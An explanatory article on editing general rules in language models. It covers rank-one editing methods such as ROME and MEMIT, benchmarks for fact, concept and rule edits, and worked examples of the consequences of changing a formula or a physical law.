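# Rule-level knowledge editing in language models: changing a general rule and checking that the change took hold

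## Facts, rules and how stored knowledge is edited

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen piece of what a trained language model knows, without retraining the model or disturbing the rest of its knowledge. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. In training it learns a great deal, such as who holds an office, where a building stands and how to work out the area of a triangle. Some of this is wrong from the start and some goes out of date. Retraining the model would fix it, but training LLaMA, a model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). Fine-tuning, which trains the existing model a little further on the one correction, is much cheaper, but *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that it tends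 to overfit. The model may learn the corrected sentence but still answer wrongly when it is reworded, or start to give wrong answers on unrelated subjects.

Most research on knowledge editing concerns fact-level edits, which change a single association, such as the city where a tower stands. A rule-level edit changes a general statement that determines the answers to many questions, such as a formula or a provision of a traffic code. Most studies of rule-level editing in language models date from 2025 and 2026, and most of their tools come from earlier work on facts.

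### The MLP block as a memory

Modern language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at each position. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at some position after layer l, then

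h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. From the last vector of the last layer the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second restores its original length. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but for some years nobody had a good account of what they were for. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each hidden unit of the MLP is a memory cell. In their account, the unit's weights in the first matrix form a key, which responds to some pattern in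 the text, and its weights in the second form a value, which raises the probability of certain next words.

They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, retrieved the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", another to text about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in the snippet that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cells, far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of cells per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it.

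Editing methods mostly use a coarser version of the same picture. They treat the whole vector of activations in the middle of the MLP as one key k, the second matrix as the memory W, and the output as the value v, so that

v = Wk.

A key in this sense represents a context, such as the point at which the model has just processed the words "Space Needle". The idea of using a matrix as a memory goes back to work by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. If all keys are perpendicular to one another and have length one, multiplying the matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … by a key returns its value without error, because the other terms become zero. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) A matrix with n columns has room for only n such keys. With more keys, some overlap, and W can only be chosen to keep the total error small. This overlap is why an edit to one memory can disturb others.

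### A fact edit, step by step

Papers on fact editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (s, r, o), such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*, such as Paris. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for doing this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Causal tracing determines where ROME edits a model. It damages the model's input, then restores internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the method pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

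The next step is to find the key, k*. The model processes the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 random scraps of text, and k* is the average activation at the last token of the name. Averaging keeps the key from depending on any one context.

The next step is a numerical search for the value, an output vector v* that would make the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that spot. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location but not what kind of thing it is. The search changes no weights. The last step is to alter W so that it maps k* to v*.

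### The rank-one update

The new matrix W' is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The symbols mean the following.

- K is a matrix whose columns are the keys that arise at this layer in ordinary text, and C = KKᵀ. C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying k* by it shrinks the parts of k* that lie along busy directions relative to the parts that lie along quiet ones.
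- v* − Wk* is the gap between the value wanted and the value that W returns now.
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is an ordinary number. Dividing the gap by it gives Λ, a column vector of the right size to close the gap exactly.

A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the update its name. The updated matrix W' maps k* to v*, as intended, because W'k* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

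Of all the matrices that send k* to v*, this one minimises the squared error over the old pairs of keys and values. To derive it, let V be the matrix of old values. If the old W was the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Requiring that W'k* = v* adds a term Λk*ᵀ, so W'C = WC + Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives the formula.

Here is a two-dimensional example of the edit. Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that every key returns itself. Suppose ordinary text produced the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. Then C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and C⁻¹ has rows (¼, 0) and (0, 1). The edit should make k* = (1, 1) return v* = (1, 6).

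- C⁻¹k* = (¼, 1), and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = ¼ + 1 = 5/4.
- The gap is (1, 6) − (1, 1) = (0, 5), so Λ = (0, 4).
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), so W' has rows (1, 0) and (1, 5).

Now W'k* = (1, 6), as required. The update introduces errors for both old keys, but the formula puts the larger error on the key that is rare in ordinary text. The common key (1, 0) returns (1, 1), an error of 1, and the rare key (0, 1) returns (0, 5), an error of 4. With the common key counted four times, the total squared error is 4 × 1 + 16 = 20. An update that ignored C would have given both keys an error of 2.5, for a total of 31.25.

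For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so at the edited layer all side effects have the same direction and differ only in size. For a good fact edit, this number should be close to its value at k* when a reworded question has the same subject, and close to zero for other subjects. ROME came fairly close to this. In a test on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 invented facts, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for all but a few of the original prompts and for 96.4% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, where the old object was still correct, the old object had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this last figure to 40.4%.

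### From image rules to language facts

The update is older than ROME and was designed to change rules. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied it to image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. They changed a church generator's rule for the tops of towers into a rule for treetops, and it then drew trees growing out of the towers. The user had to supply one example or a handful, and a change took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor. In these networks a key is the set of features at one location in the image, and much the same key arises at corresponding places in many images, so changing one association affects an unlimited number of pictures.

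A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the method to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Their running example is a car with wooden wheels, which a classifier may fail to recognise. The edit maps the key for "wooden wheel" to the value that the network already produces for an ordinary wheel. If this works, the classifier should also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels, although the edit used only a car.

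They also tried a more practical case, vehicles on snowy roads. They edited the classifier using a single picture of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road, and it then made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture brought no improvement. The edit slightly lowered accuracy on 246 standard test images that contained snow, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

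ROME reused the algebra from the image papers but changed only one property of one named subject, rather than a concept wherever it appeared. Its edits also work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the statement "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues also stated that they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which makes up much of the content of rules.

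Research on editing image models has continued separately. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use the same update to remove planted backdoors and reliance on misleading cues from image classifiers, and find that no single layer is best for every edit.

### The standard editors

Six methods come up again and again in the studies of rule editing. All date from 2021 to 2023.

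- ROME makes the rank-one update described above, for one fact in one layer.
- MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several MLP layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out, it has the same aim as ROME but accepts a least-squares fit to the new pairs where ROME insists on an exact one.
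- MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, uses small auxiliary networks, trained beforehand, to convert the raw fine-tuning signal for a correction into a more targeted change of weights.
- GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and attaches a codebook of keys and values to one layer. A stored value replaces the layer's output only when the input falls within a set distance of a stored key.
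- LoRA is a general fine-tuning method that editing studies use for comparison. As *LoRA* (2021) describes it, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts small low-rank matrices added to each layer.
- In-context editing, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, applied to facts, changes no weights either. It places an editing prompt with the new fact in front of the user's question, a procedure that *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) writes as simply joining two strings of text.

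### How a rule differs from a fact

A rule is a statement that gives an answer for every case in an open-ended set, including cases that nobody has written down. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drunk-driving penalty in which a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80% brings a six-month licence suspension and a $1,000 fine. A driver at 0.56% is one instance, and every other value in that range gives another. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas. One of its edits changes the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b), which is mathematically false but makes it easy to tell whether an answer comes from the edit or from what the model knew before.

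| | Fact | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example of an edit | The Space Needle is in Paris | The geometric mean of a and b is √(a + b) |
| Answers that must change | One, in all its wordings | One for each case on which the old and new rules disagree |
| Forms | A single association | Formula, verbal description, worked instance |
| Success | The new object appears for this subject and others keep theirs | All forms agree, and cases absent from the edit come out right |

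The difference in the first row of the table is less sharp than it looks. Editing a fact can change other answers too. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. And a rule edit leaves some answers under the rule unchanged. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 2 is 2 under both the old and the new formula. Still, a rule edit must change an unlimited number of answers, so any test can only check a sample. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues averages about ten instances per rule in law, 5.5 in medicine and 13.4 in history.

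The two groups differ on which forms of a rule an edit should contain. Wang and colleagues write a rule as R = (s, f, d, i), where s is the subject, f the formula, d the description and i a worked instance, such as √(16 + 9) = 5. Their edit has to install the formula, the description and the instance. Zhou and colleagues include only the general statement in the edit and test it with instances that should follow from it. Two different benchmarks are also called RuleEdit. One is the legal, medical and historical collection by Zhou and colleagues. The other is a set of 80 mathematical rules by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which Wang and colleagues extended to 200 rules of mathematics and physics as RuleEdit-200. The published name of the original 80 rules has no number, so the label RuleEdit-80 is used only to distinguish them from the collection by Zhou and colleagues.

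One reason the rank-one update suits facts better than rules is that it makes a shift in one fixed direction. In the image papers, a "rule" was one substitution repeated everywhere, such as giving every tower a tree or counting every wooden wheel as a wheel, so one fixed value works for all cases. The drunk-driving penalty is somewhat similar because every driver in the band gets the same sentence, and a single edit might reach them all if the model forms similar keys for 0.56% and 0.31%. The geometric mean is different because the answer changes with the inputs. Under the new formula, 16 and 9 must give 5, while 144 and 25 must give 13, and a fixed shift does not itself compute both answers. Later layers would have to do the arithmetic. Because those layers are nonlinear, whether they would do so has to be tested by experiment and cannot be derived from the algebra of one matrix.

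## Deciding whether a change calls for a rule edit

The drink-driving provision discussed earlier sets a six-month suspension for readings between 0.20% and 0.80%. If a language model has learned this penalty and a court then shortens one driver's suspension, a single fact is out of date and the provision still stands. If parliament raises the suspension to twelve months, every answer for readings in that range is out of date, including answers about drivers who haven't been stopped yet. The table gives five ways to handle a change, with an invented example of each.

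| What changes | What to do | When this fits |
|---|---|---|
| A court alters the sentences of three named drivers | Edit each case | The affected cases form a short, closed list |
| A laboratory corrects Tom's reading from 0.15% to 0.56% | Edit the reading and derive the penalty from the provision | A fact changes and the rule does not |
| The law starts to count electric scooters as vehicles | Edit the definition of "vehicle" | A category gains or loses members |
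| The suspension rises to twelve months | Edit the rule | Answers change for an open-ended set of cases, and the model has to know the rule unaided |
| The suspension rises to twelve months | Put the new provision in the prompt | Someone, or some program, can find the right provision for each question |

### Editing every case

Case-by-case editing needs no new method, because each case is an ordinary fact edit, but it can require many edits. If readings are given to two decimal places, the band from 0.20% to 0.80% contains 61 values, so one change in the law would take 61 edits. Even then, a question about a reading of 0.565%, which falls between two edited values, might still get the old answer.

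Such edits can damage a model as they accumulate. When Zhou and colleagues used ROME to edit one case after another in LLaMA-2-7B, the success rate of the edits fell from 93.33% to 6.44%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems unrelated to the edits, fell from 97.65% to zero. The researchers call this damage over-editing. Their paper does not explain how they computed the GSM8K score, and 97.65% is far above what LLaMA-2-7B normally achieves, so the starting figure is hard to interpret, but a final score of zero means the model lost the ability that the test measured.

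The collapse may come from the ROME formula's matrix C, which is estimated from Wikipedia text and does not include earlier edits. A later edit can therefore disturb an earlier one, and the small errors from each edit add up.

This is good evidence against making long series of ROME edits, but it doesn't show how other editors would do on the same cases. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the weights, still gave most of its new answers after many edits in other tests by Zhou and colleagues, although those edits were rules. The experiment also doesn't show that rule edits are safe, since ROME broke down in those other tests too. The main reason to prefer a rule edit here is that one edit would replace 61.

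### Editing one fact under a fixed rule

When a laboratory corrects Tom's reading, the provision stays the same and determines his new penalty. Ideally, the model would infer that penalty after an edit to the reading alone. Editing methods often fail to achieve this, so two research groups built systems that first work out the consequences of an edit and then add them as further edits.

*Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) introduced RULE-KE. It takes its rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using AMIE-3, a program that searches for patterns that hold across many entries. One such rule is that a company's owner is the boss of anyone who works there. If an edit moves Tom from Amazon to Twitter, RULE-KE proceeds as follows.

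1. It compares the edited relation, "works for", with the relations in each rule. It keeps the rules that match closely, and it favours rules that hold more often.
2. It inserts Tom and Twitter into the rule and looks for the missing piece, the owner of Twitter. It searches the other edits first and then asks a language model.
3. It adds the conclusion, that Tom's boss is Elon Musk, to the list of edits.

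RULE-KE sometimes has to search backwards. For example, if the edit concerns Twitter's owner, RULE-KE must find the people who work at Twitter. Backward searches succeeded less often, mainly because such questions have many right answers.

On a set of questions that Cheng and colleagues wrote, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answered 15.14% correctly after single edits with MEMIT and 29.07% when RULE-KE added the derived edits. When they made all the edits at once, the scores were 0.54% and 0.95%, so the derived edits helped little once MEMIT was already failing. Systems that keep edits in an external memory scored higher. With all the edits in place, the derived edits raised the score of the best one, TEMPLE-MQA, from 14.19% to 27.70%. They also increased the memory to about 3.9 times its original size and made the right entry harder to find. Accuracy fell slightly on questions that no edit affected.

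*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Wikidata, but it prompts the language model itself to rate how generally each candidate rule holds and keeps those rated true or usually true, about 180 of 3,120. For example, if an edit gives Alice a new father, the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse applies. ChainEdit prompts the model for the name of the new father's spouse, gets "Mary", and changes Alice's mother to Mary together with the original edit.

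ChainEdit was tested on RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change, or stay the same, after an edit to a related fact. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 18.6% of questions about logical consequences with MEMIT alone and 58.7% with ChainEdit. Reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because MEMIT handles several simultaneous edits about the same subject poorly. With a version of MEMIT that corrects this flaw, accuracy on the consequences was 61.5% and reliability was 98.2%.

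ChainEdit writes consequences into the model directly, using rules mined for the relations that occur in the benchmark, so the improvement does not show that the model learned to reason from the new fact. Without ChainEdit, the model stayed at 33.1% even when the question supplied the intermediate fact it needed. For the main results, the researchers also made only one edit at a time and undid it before the next. In batches of 100 edits, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still reached 52.1%, compared with 21.9% without ChainEdit.

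A fixed rule does not always determine what should follow from an edit. Siblings normally have the same father, so if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, one of them may need a new father, but the rule does not determine which. Dong and colleagues store both possibilities and let the user choose. Some of their rules also have exceptions, since a father's spouse is not always the mother. A penalty provision is clearer on both counts because it runs in one direction, from the reading to the penalty, and a statute can list its exceptions. But the rules in RULE-KE and ChainEdit link people, places and organisations by chains of relations and contain no numerical bands, so somebody would have to add the drink-driving provision by hand.

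### Testing the consequences without help

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) examined how far ordinary editors carry an edit through to its consequences. They took edits from two existing benchmarks and collected related facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They used AMIE3 to mine rules from these facts and a language model to turn the rules into questions. In their example, an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia. One mined rule is that spouses share a citizenship, so the edited model should also give her husband's citizenship as Australian.

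The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A restricted form of fine-tuning on GPT-2 large had the largest gap, scoring 24.58 on the edited facts and 0.45 on their consequences. ROME on GPT-2 medium scored 16.36 and 8.67.

These numbers are weak evidence about how edits spread. All the models were versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no editor scored above 25 even on the facts it had edited. When an edit fails, there is no reason to expect its consequences to appear. The rule about spouses is also only a tendency. One spouse can change citizenship without the other, so a model that leaves the husband's nationality alone may well be right.

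Some of the generated questions have little to do with their rules. One asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, but its rule is about pages that share a thumbnail image. The results for Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes individual units in the network, point to the same problem. On GPT-2 XL, the method scored 1.34 on the edited facts but 14.26 on their supposed consequences. A model can hardly infer consequences from a fact it has not learned, so it probably answered many of these questions from what it knew before the edit.

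RULE-KE, ChainEdit and this benchmark all change facts, not rules, so they can handle Tom's corrected reading but not a new penalty. After parliament raises the suspension to twelve months, a system that still held the old six-month rule would derive a six-month suspension for Tom and write it into the model as a new edit.

### Editing a definition

Sometimes the text of a provision stays the same but one of its terms changes meaning. If the law starts to count electric scooters as vehicles, drunk scooter riders face the same suspension as drunk car drivers. An edit to the definition of "vehicle" should then extend the suspension to scooter riders and leave it unchanged for car drivers.

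*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, the first benchmark for edits of this kind. It contains 452 concepts from DBpedia and 8,767 examples of them. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For instance, if "publisher" came to mean "very tall building", Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher. The benchmark therefore tests whether the model still assigns known examples to the concept, and measures the net share that it drops.

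Models often learned the new definition without applying it. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had a reliability of 100%, but only 0.66% of the examples dropped out. GPT-4 judged 366 of the definitions the model wrote freely to be closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old, so a failure to absorb the wording does not fully explain this result. ROME had a lower reliability, 92.46%, but 32.74% of the examples dropped out. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B gave 100% reliability and no net change in the examples. Judging these edits by the definition alone would have favored fine-tuning, even though ROME changed the examples more.

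ConceptEdit tests whether old examples stop belonging to a concept after an edit, and *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether new ones start to belong. *RelEdit* again uses 452 edits, and adds questions about examples of the other concept, unrelated examples, and where the edited concept now belongs in the concept hierarchy. It also proposes an editor, MICE, which keeps the new definitions in an external memory and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. The table gives some of the results for LLaMA-2-7B, in percent, for edits where both concepts belong to the same broad class.

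| Method | Reliability | Old examples that leave | New examples that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.02 | 15.93 | 11.06 |
| ROME | 99.66 | 40.71 | 19.47 |
| MEMIT | 96.86 | 34.07 | 25.66 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.35 | 6.86 | 38.50 |
| MICE | 92.32 | 18.32 | 45.58 |

RelEdit calls the last column "portability", a narrower use of the word than in studies of rules. ROME was the best method at removing old examples and MICE at admitting new ones, but each failed more than half the time even at the task it did best.

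The two columns have to be read together because a model that accepts every example gets a perfect score on the new ones. GPT-2 XL edited with MEND came close to this, accepting 98.23% of the new examples and rejecting only 0.22% of the old ones.

It is hard to say how far these figures apply to a change in the law, because both benchmarks replace one definition with a quite different one, while legal definitions more often change at the edges. The example Niu and colleagues use is also a milder change, from defining gender as a binary classification by biological sex to defining it as a personal identity that also involves psychology. "Non-binary" should then enter the category while "male" and "female" stay, but the score for old examples would count keeping them as a failure. It would also wrongly count it as a failure if a model still classed cars as vehicles after the definition was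 widened to include scooters.

Definition edits also seem to degrade a model faster than fact edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after 100 successive ROME edits on the ConceptEdit data, both the success of the edits and the model's general abilities were very low, while both were still relatively high after the same number of fact edits. One abstract edit may therefore do more damage than one concrete edit, which would offset part of the advantage of needing fewer abstract edits.

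A definition, like a rule, settles an open-ended set of cases. But ConceptEdit and RelEdit test only whether a model can tell what belongs to a concept. Zhou and colleagues object that ConceptEdit therefore doesn't measure how a changed penalty affects actual cases. A model could correctly classify a scooter as a vehicle and still give the wrong penalty for riding it drunk.

### Supplying the rule in the prompt

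The simplest way to handle the twelve-month suspension is to leave the model unchanged and put the new provision in the prompt before each question. This works for one provision if somebody knows it applies. It becomes harder when the model has to find the right rule among hundreds or thousands.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) measured this difficulty with RuleWorld, a collection of 4.94 million invented rules, typically of the form "If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns." Because the rules are arbitrary, a model cannot answer from what it learned in training. Some questions need a single rule, others need up to eight independent rules, and the hardest need a chain of up to four steps, each using the conclusion of the one before.

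With 1,000 rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 77.6% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8%. Chains of rules caused most of the errors. With the rules in plain English, GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% on questions that needed one rule and 46.7% on chains, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% and 64.3%. Newer models may do better. When the researchers gave three other models only the rules each question required, scores ranged from 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in English or logical notation. Irrelevant rules thus accounted for much of the difficulty, though some errors remained without them.

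A search program can choose which rules go into the prompt, but this did not solve the problem in RuleWorld. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, averaged about 30% with all 1,000 rules in the prompt and 29% with the best of three search methods. Searching is hard because the questions share few words with the rules needed to answer them. Statutes may be easier to search, since a question about drink-driving, for example, will often use the same terms as the provision.

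Yu and colleagues propose DynaRule, a system between prompting and editing. It turns each rule into vectors and inserts them into the attention blocks of Qwen2.5-7B, whose original weights stay almost entirely frozen. Small added components learn to select the relevant rules. While answering, the model can produce a special marker that triggers a new selection, so each step of a chain gets its own rules. With 1,000 rules, DynaRule averaged 89.4%, higher than both large prompted models.

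The comparison favours DynaRule, because it had trained on questions about the same pool of rules, while the prompted models had not seen those rules before the test. DynaRule still worked on rules outside its training pool, but less well, scoring 50.2% on new rules and 57.0% on the familiar pool when there were 10,000 rules. RuleWorld also does not test whether a model can set aside an older version of a rule that it learned in training, because its rules are invented. When the law changes, a model that reads about a twelve-month suspension may still retain the six-month one.

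### When to edit the rule itself

A rule edit makes sense when a change alters the answers for an open-ended set of cases and the prompt cannot be relied on to include the new rule. Users may not know that a law has changed, so they will not paste in the new provision. A model may also need the new penalty partway through a longer task, such as advising a driver on whether to contest a charge, when no search program has retrieved the provision.

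The rule should also be stable, because every further edit to the weights adds to the damage that Zhou and colleagues observed with ROME, while a prompt takes seconds to correct. A fine that the government adjusts every few months is better kept in the prompt or an external memory.

The last consideration is whether anyone still needs the old rule. A court sentencing a driver for an offence committed before the change may still have to apply the six-month suspension. If an edit only replaces six months with twelve, the model will give the wrong answer in that case. A prompt can include both versions with their dates, and a rule edit has to do the same by teaching the model that the suspension is twelve months for offences from a given day onward and six months for earlier ones.

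## Stating the new rule and what should follow from it

A fact edit takes one sentence to state, but a rule edit takes more thought. The editor has to decide which cases the new rule covers, whether it has exceptions, and what happens to statements that relied on the old rule. The formula, the description and the worked instance also have to agree. Changing the geometric mean from √(ab) to √(a + b) raises all of these issues, even though it only replaces a multiplication with an addition.

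### What follows from the new geometric mean

The geometric mean is a kind of average that multiplies where the ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds. The table compares it with the edited version.

| Numbers | Old geometric mean | New geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 9 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 and 1.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0 and 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 9 and 27 | 9 | Undefined |

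The pair 3 and 1.5 gives the same result under both formulas because its product and sum are both 4.5. Any pair (a, b) with b = a/(a − 1) also has an equal product and sum, so such pairs are useless for checking whether an edit worked.

Most of the other rows break properties that people expect of an average. The new mean of 16 and 9 is smaller than both numbers. The mean of a number with itself should be that number, but the new formula gives √(2a), which equals a only when a is 0 or 2.

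The best-known theorem about the geometric mean, that for two non-negative numbers it is never larger than the arithmetic mean, also fails. If s is the sum a + b, the theorem under the new formula requires √s ≤ s/2, which for positive s is true only when s is at least 4. For example, the numbers 1 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 1 but a new geometric mean of √2, or about 1.41.

The new formula also gives different lengths depending on the unit used. The old geometric mean of 16 cm and 9 cm is 12 cm, or 120 mm if the lengths are first converted to millimetres, which is the same length. The new formula gives 5 cm when the inputs are in centimetres but √250 mm, or about 15.8 mm, when they are in millimetres. An editor who wants the new rule to apply to lengths would have to specify a unit.

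### What the edited model should assert

How we interpret the edit determines which of these consequences the model should accept. The edit could give the words "geometric mean" a new meaning and leave the rest of mathematics unchanged, or it could change the quantity that people used to call the geometric mean.

A right-angled triangle with sides of 15, 20 and 25 shows why the choice matters. A line drawn from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, is 12 long and cuts that side into pieces of 9 and 16. Textbooks state that the line's length is the geometric mean of the two pieces. After the edit, a model could keep this statement and give the length as 5. But then the smaller inner triangle would have short sides of 5 and 9, and by Pythagoras' theorem its longest side would be about 10.3, when it is 15. To keep the statement, the model would have to give up Pythagoras' theorem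 too. If the edit changed only what the name "geometric mean" refers to, the line is still 12 long and the statement is false.

Only the first reading works here, since it creates no contradictions, and it answers most of the questions above. The edited model should assert that the geometric mean of 8 and 8 is 4. It should deny that the arithmetic mean is always at least as large as the geometric mean. But it should still accept that √(ab) never exceeds (a + b)/2, because that statement doesn't use the term "geometric mean". A model that learned the verbal and symbolic forms of this theorem together may well get one of them wrong after the edit. Niu and colleagues point out that most tests of edited definitions neglect related beliefs of this kind.

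An editor who reads the edit as a redefinition still has several choices to make. The new formula covers two numbers, but the geometric mean is defined for any number of values. When Wang and colleagues examine where a model stores the old rule, they also ask for the geometric mean of 3, 9 and 27, which is 9 under that rule. Under the new rule, the answer could be the square root of the sum (6.24), the cube root of the sum (3.39) or still 9, and the edit gives no basis for choosing among them.

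Changing the formula also changes which inputs it can take. The numbers −1 and 5 have no real geometric mean under the old formula, since their product is negative, but the new formula gives 2. The editor has to decide whether the new rule should cover negative numbers.

An exception could preserve a property that the new formula breaks, but it could also make the result jump between nearly identical inputs. For example, if the editor kept the old mean for two equal numbers, 8 and 8 would give 8, while 8 and 8.01 would give about 4.

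The rule's instance, description and formula have to match, but some specify the rule more fully than others, so an editor who writes all three may state three slightly different rules. The instance "16 and 9 give 5" fits the square root of the sum, but it also fits a fifth of the sum. Wang and colleagues' description, "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers", could cover three or more numbers, while their formula contains only a and b.

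### Changing a law of nature

Unlike a mathematical definition, which people can change as they please, a law of nature describes how things behave. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models to study how firmly the models held them. One claim was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, which would make the force between two masses F = Gm₁m₂/r³.

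Some consequences follow directly. A planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M needs an inward force of mv²/r, where v is its speed. If gravity supplies that force, then

GMm/r³ = mv²/r, so v = √(GM)/r.

The period T is the circumference divided by the speed:

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√(GM).

Under the real law, the same steps give T = 2πr^1.5/√(GM). Periods under the inverse cube law therefore grow with r² instead of r^1.5. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year would last 2.32 Earth years instead of 1.88.

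This calculation compares Mars with Earth but doesn't give the length of Earth's year. That length depends on G, and someone has to choose a new value for G because a force that falls with r³ needs a constant with different units.

- If G keeps the same number in metres, kilograms and seconds, the Sun's pull on Earth becomes about 150 billion times weaker. A circular orbit at Earth's distance would take about 387,000 years.
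- If G is large enough for the Sun to pull on Earth as hard as it does now, the year stays the same. But Earth would then pull on the Moon 389 times harder, and a lunar orbit at the present distance would take 1.4 days instead of 27.3.
- If G is chosen to preserve the month, the year becomes almost 20 times longer.

No single value preserves both the year and the month. Circular orbits are also unstable under an inverse cube law, so a planet with the slightest inward or outward motion would spiral into its star or drift away from it. Earth's real orbit is slightly elliptical, so a strict physicist might reply that Earth would have no lasting year.

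### Why the consequences are hard to fix

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that uncertainty of this kind affects knowledge editing in general. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Their standard is Bayesian, meaning that beliefs come in degrees and the rules of probability determine how evidence should change them. They list twelve open problems, mostly using facts as examples, and four of the problems directly concern rules.

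The problem of many possible worlds arises when new information is consistent with more than one possible world. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but similarity is often hard to judge. If a year had many more months, for example, it's unclear whether a world with our year and a 1.4-day month would be more like ours than a world with our month and a 20-year year. Hase and colleagues add that denying a true statement tends to leave many worlds possible, since the denial doesn't say what is true instead. For example, a model that learns only that the six-month suspension for drunk drivers has been repealed can't tell whether an older penalty returns or no penalty applies.

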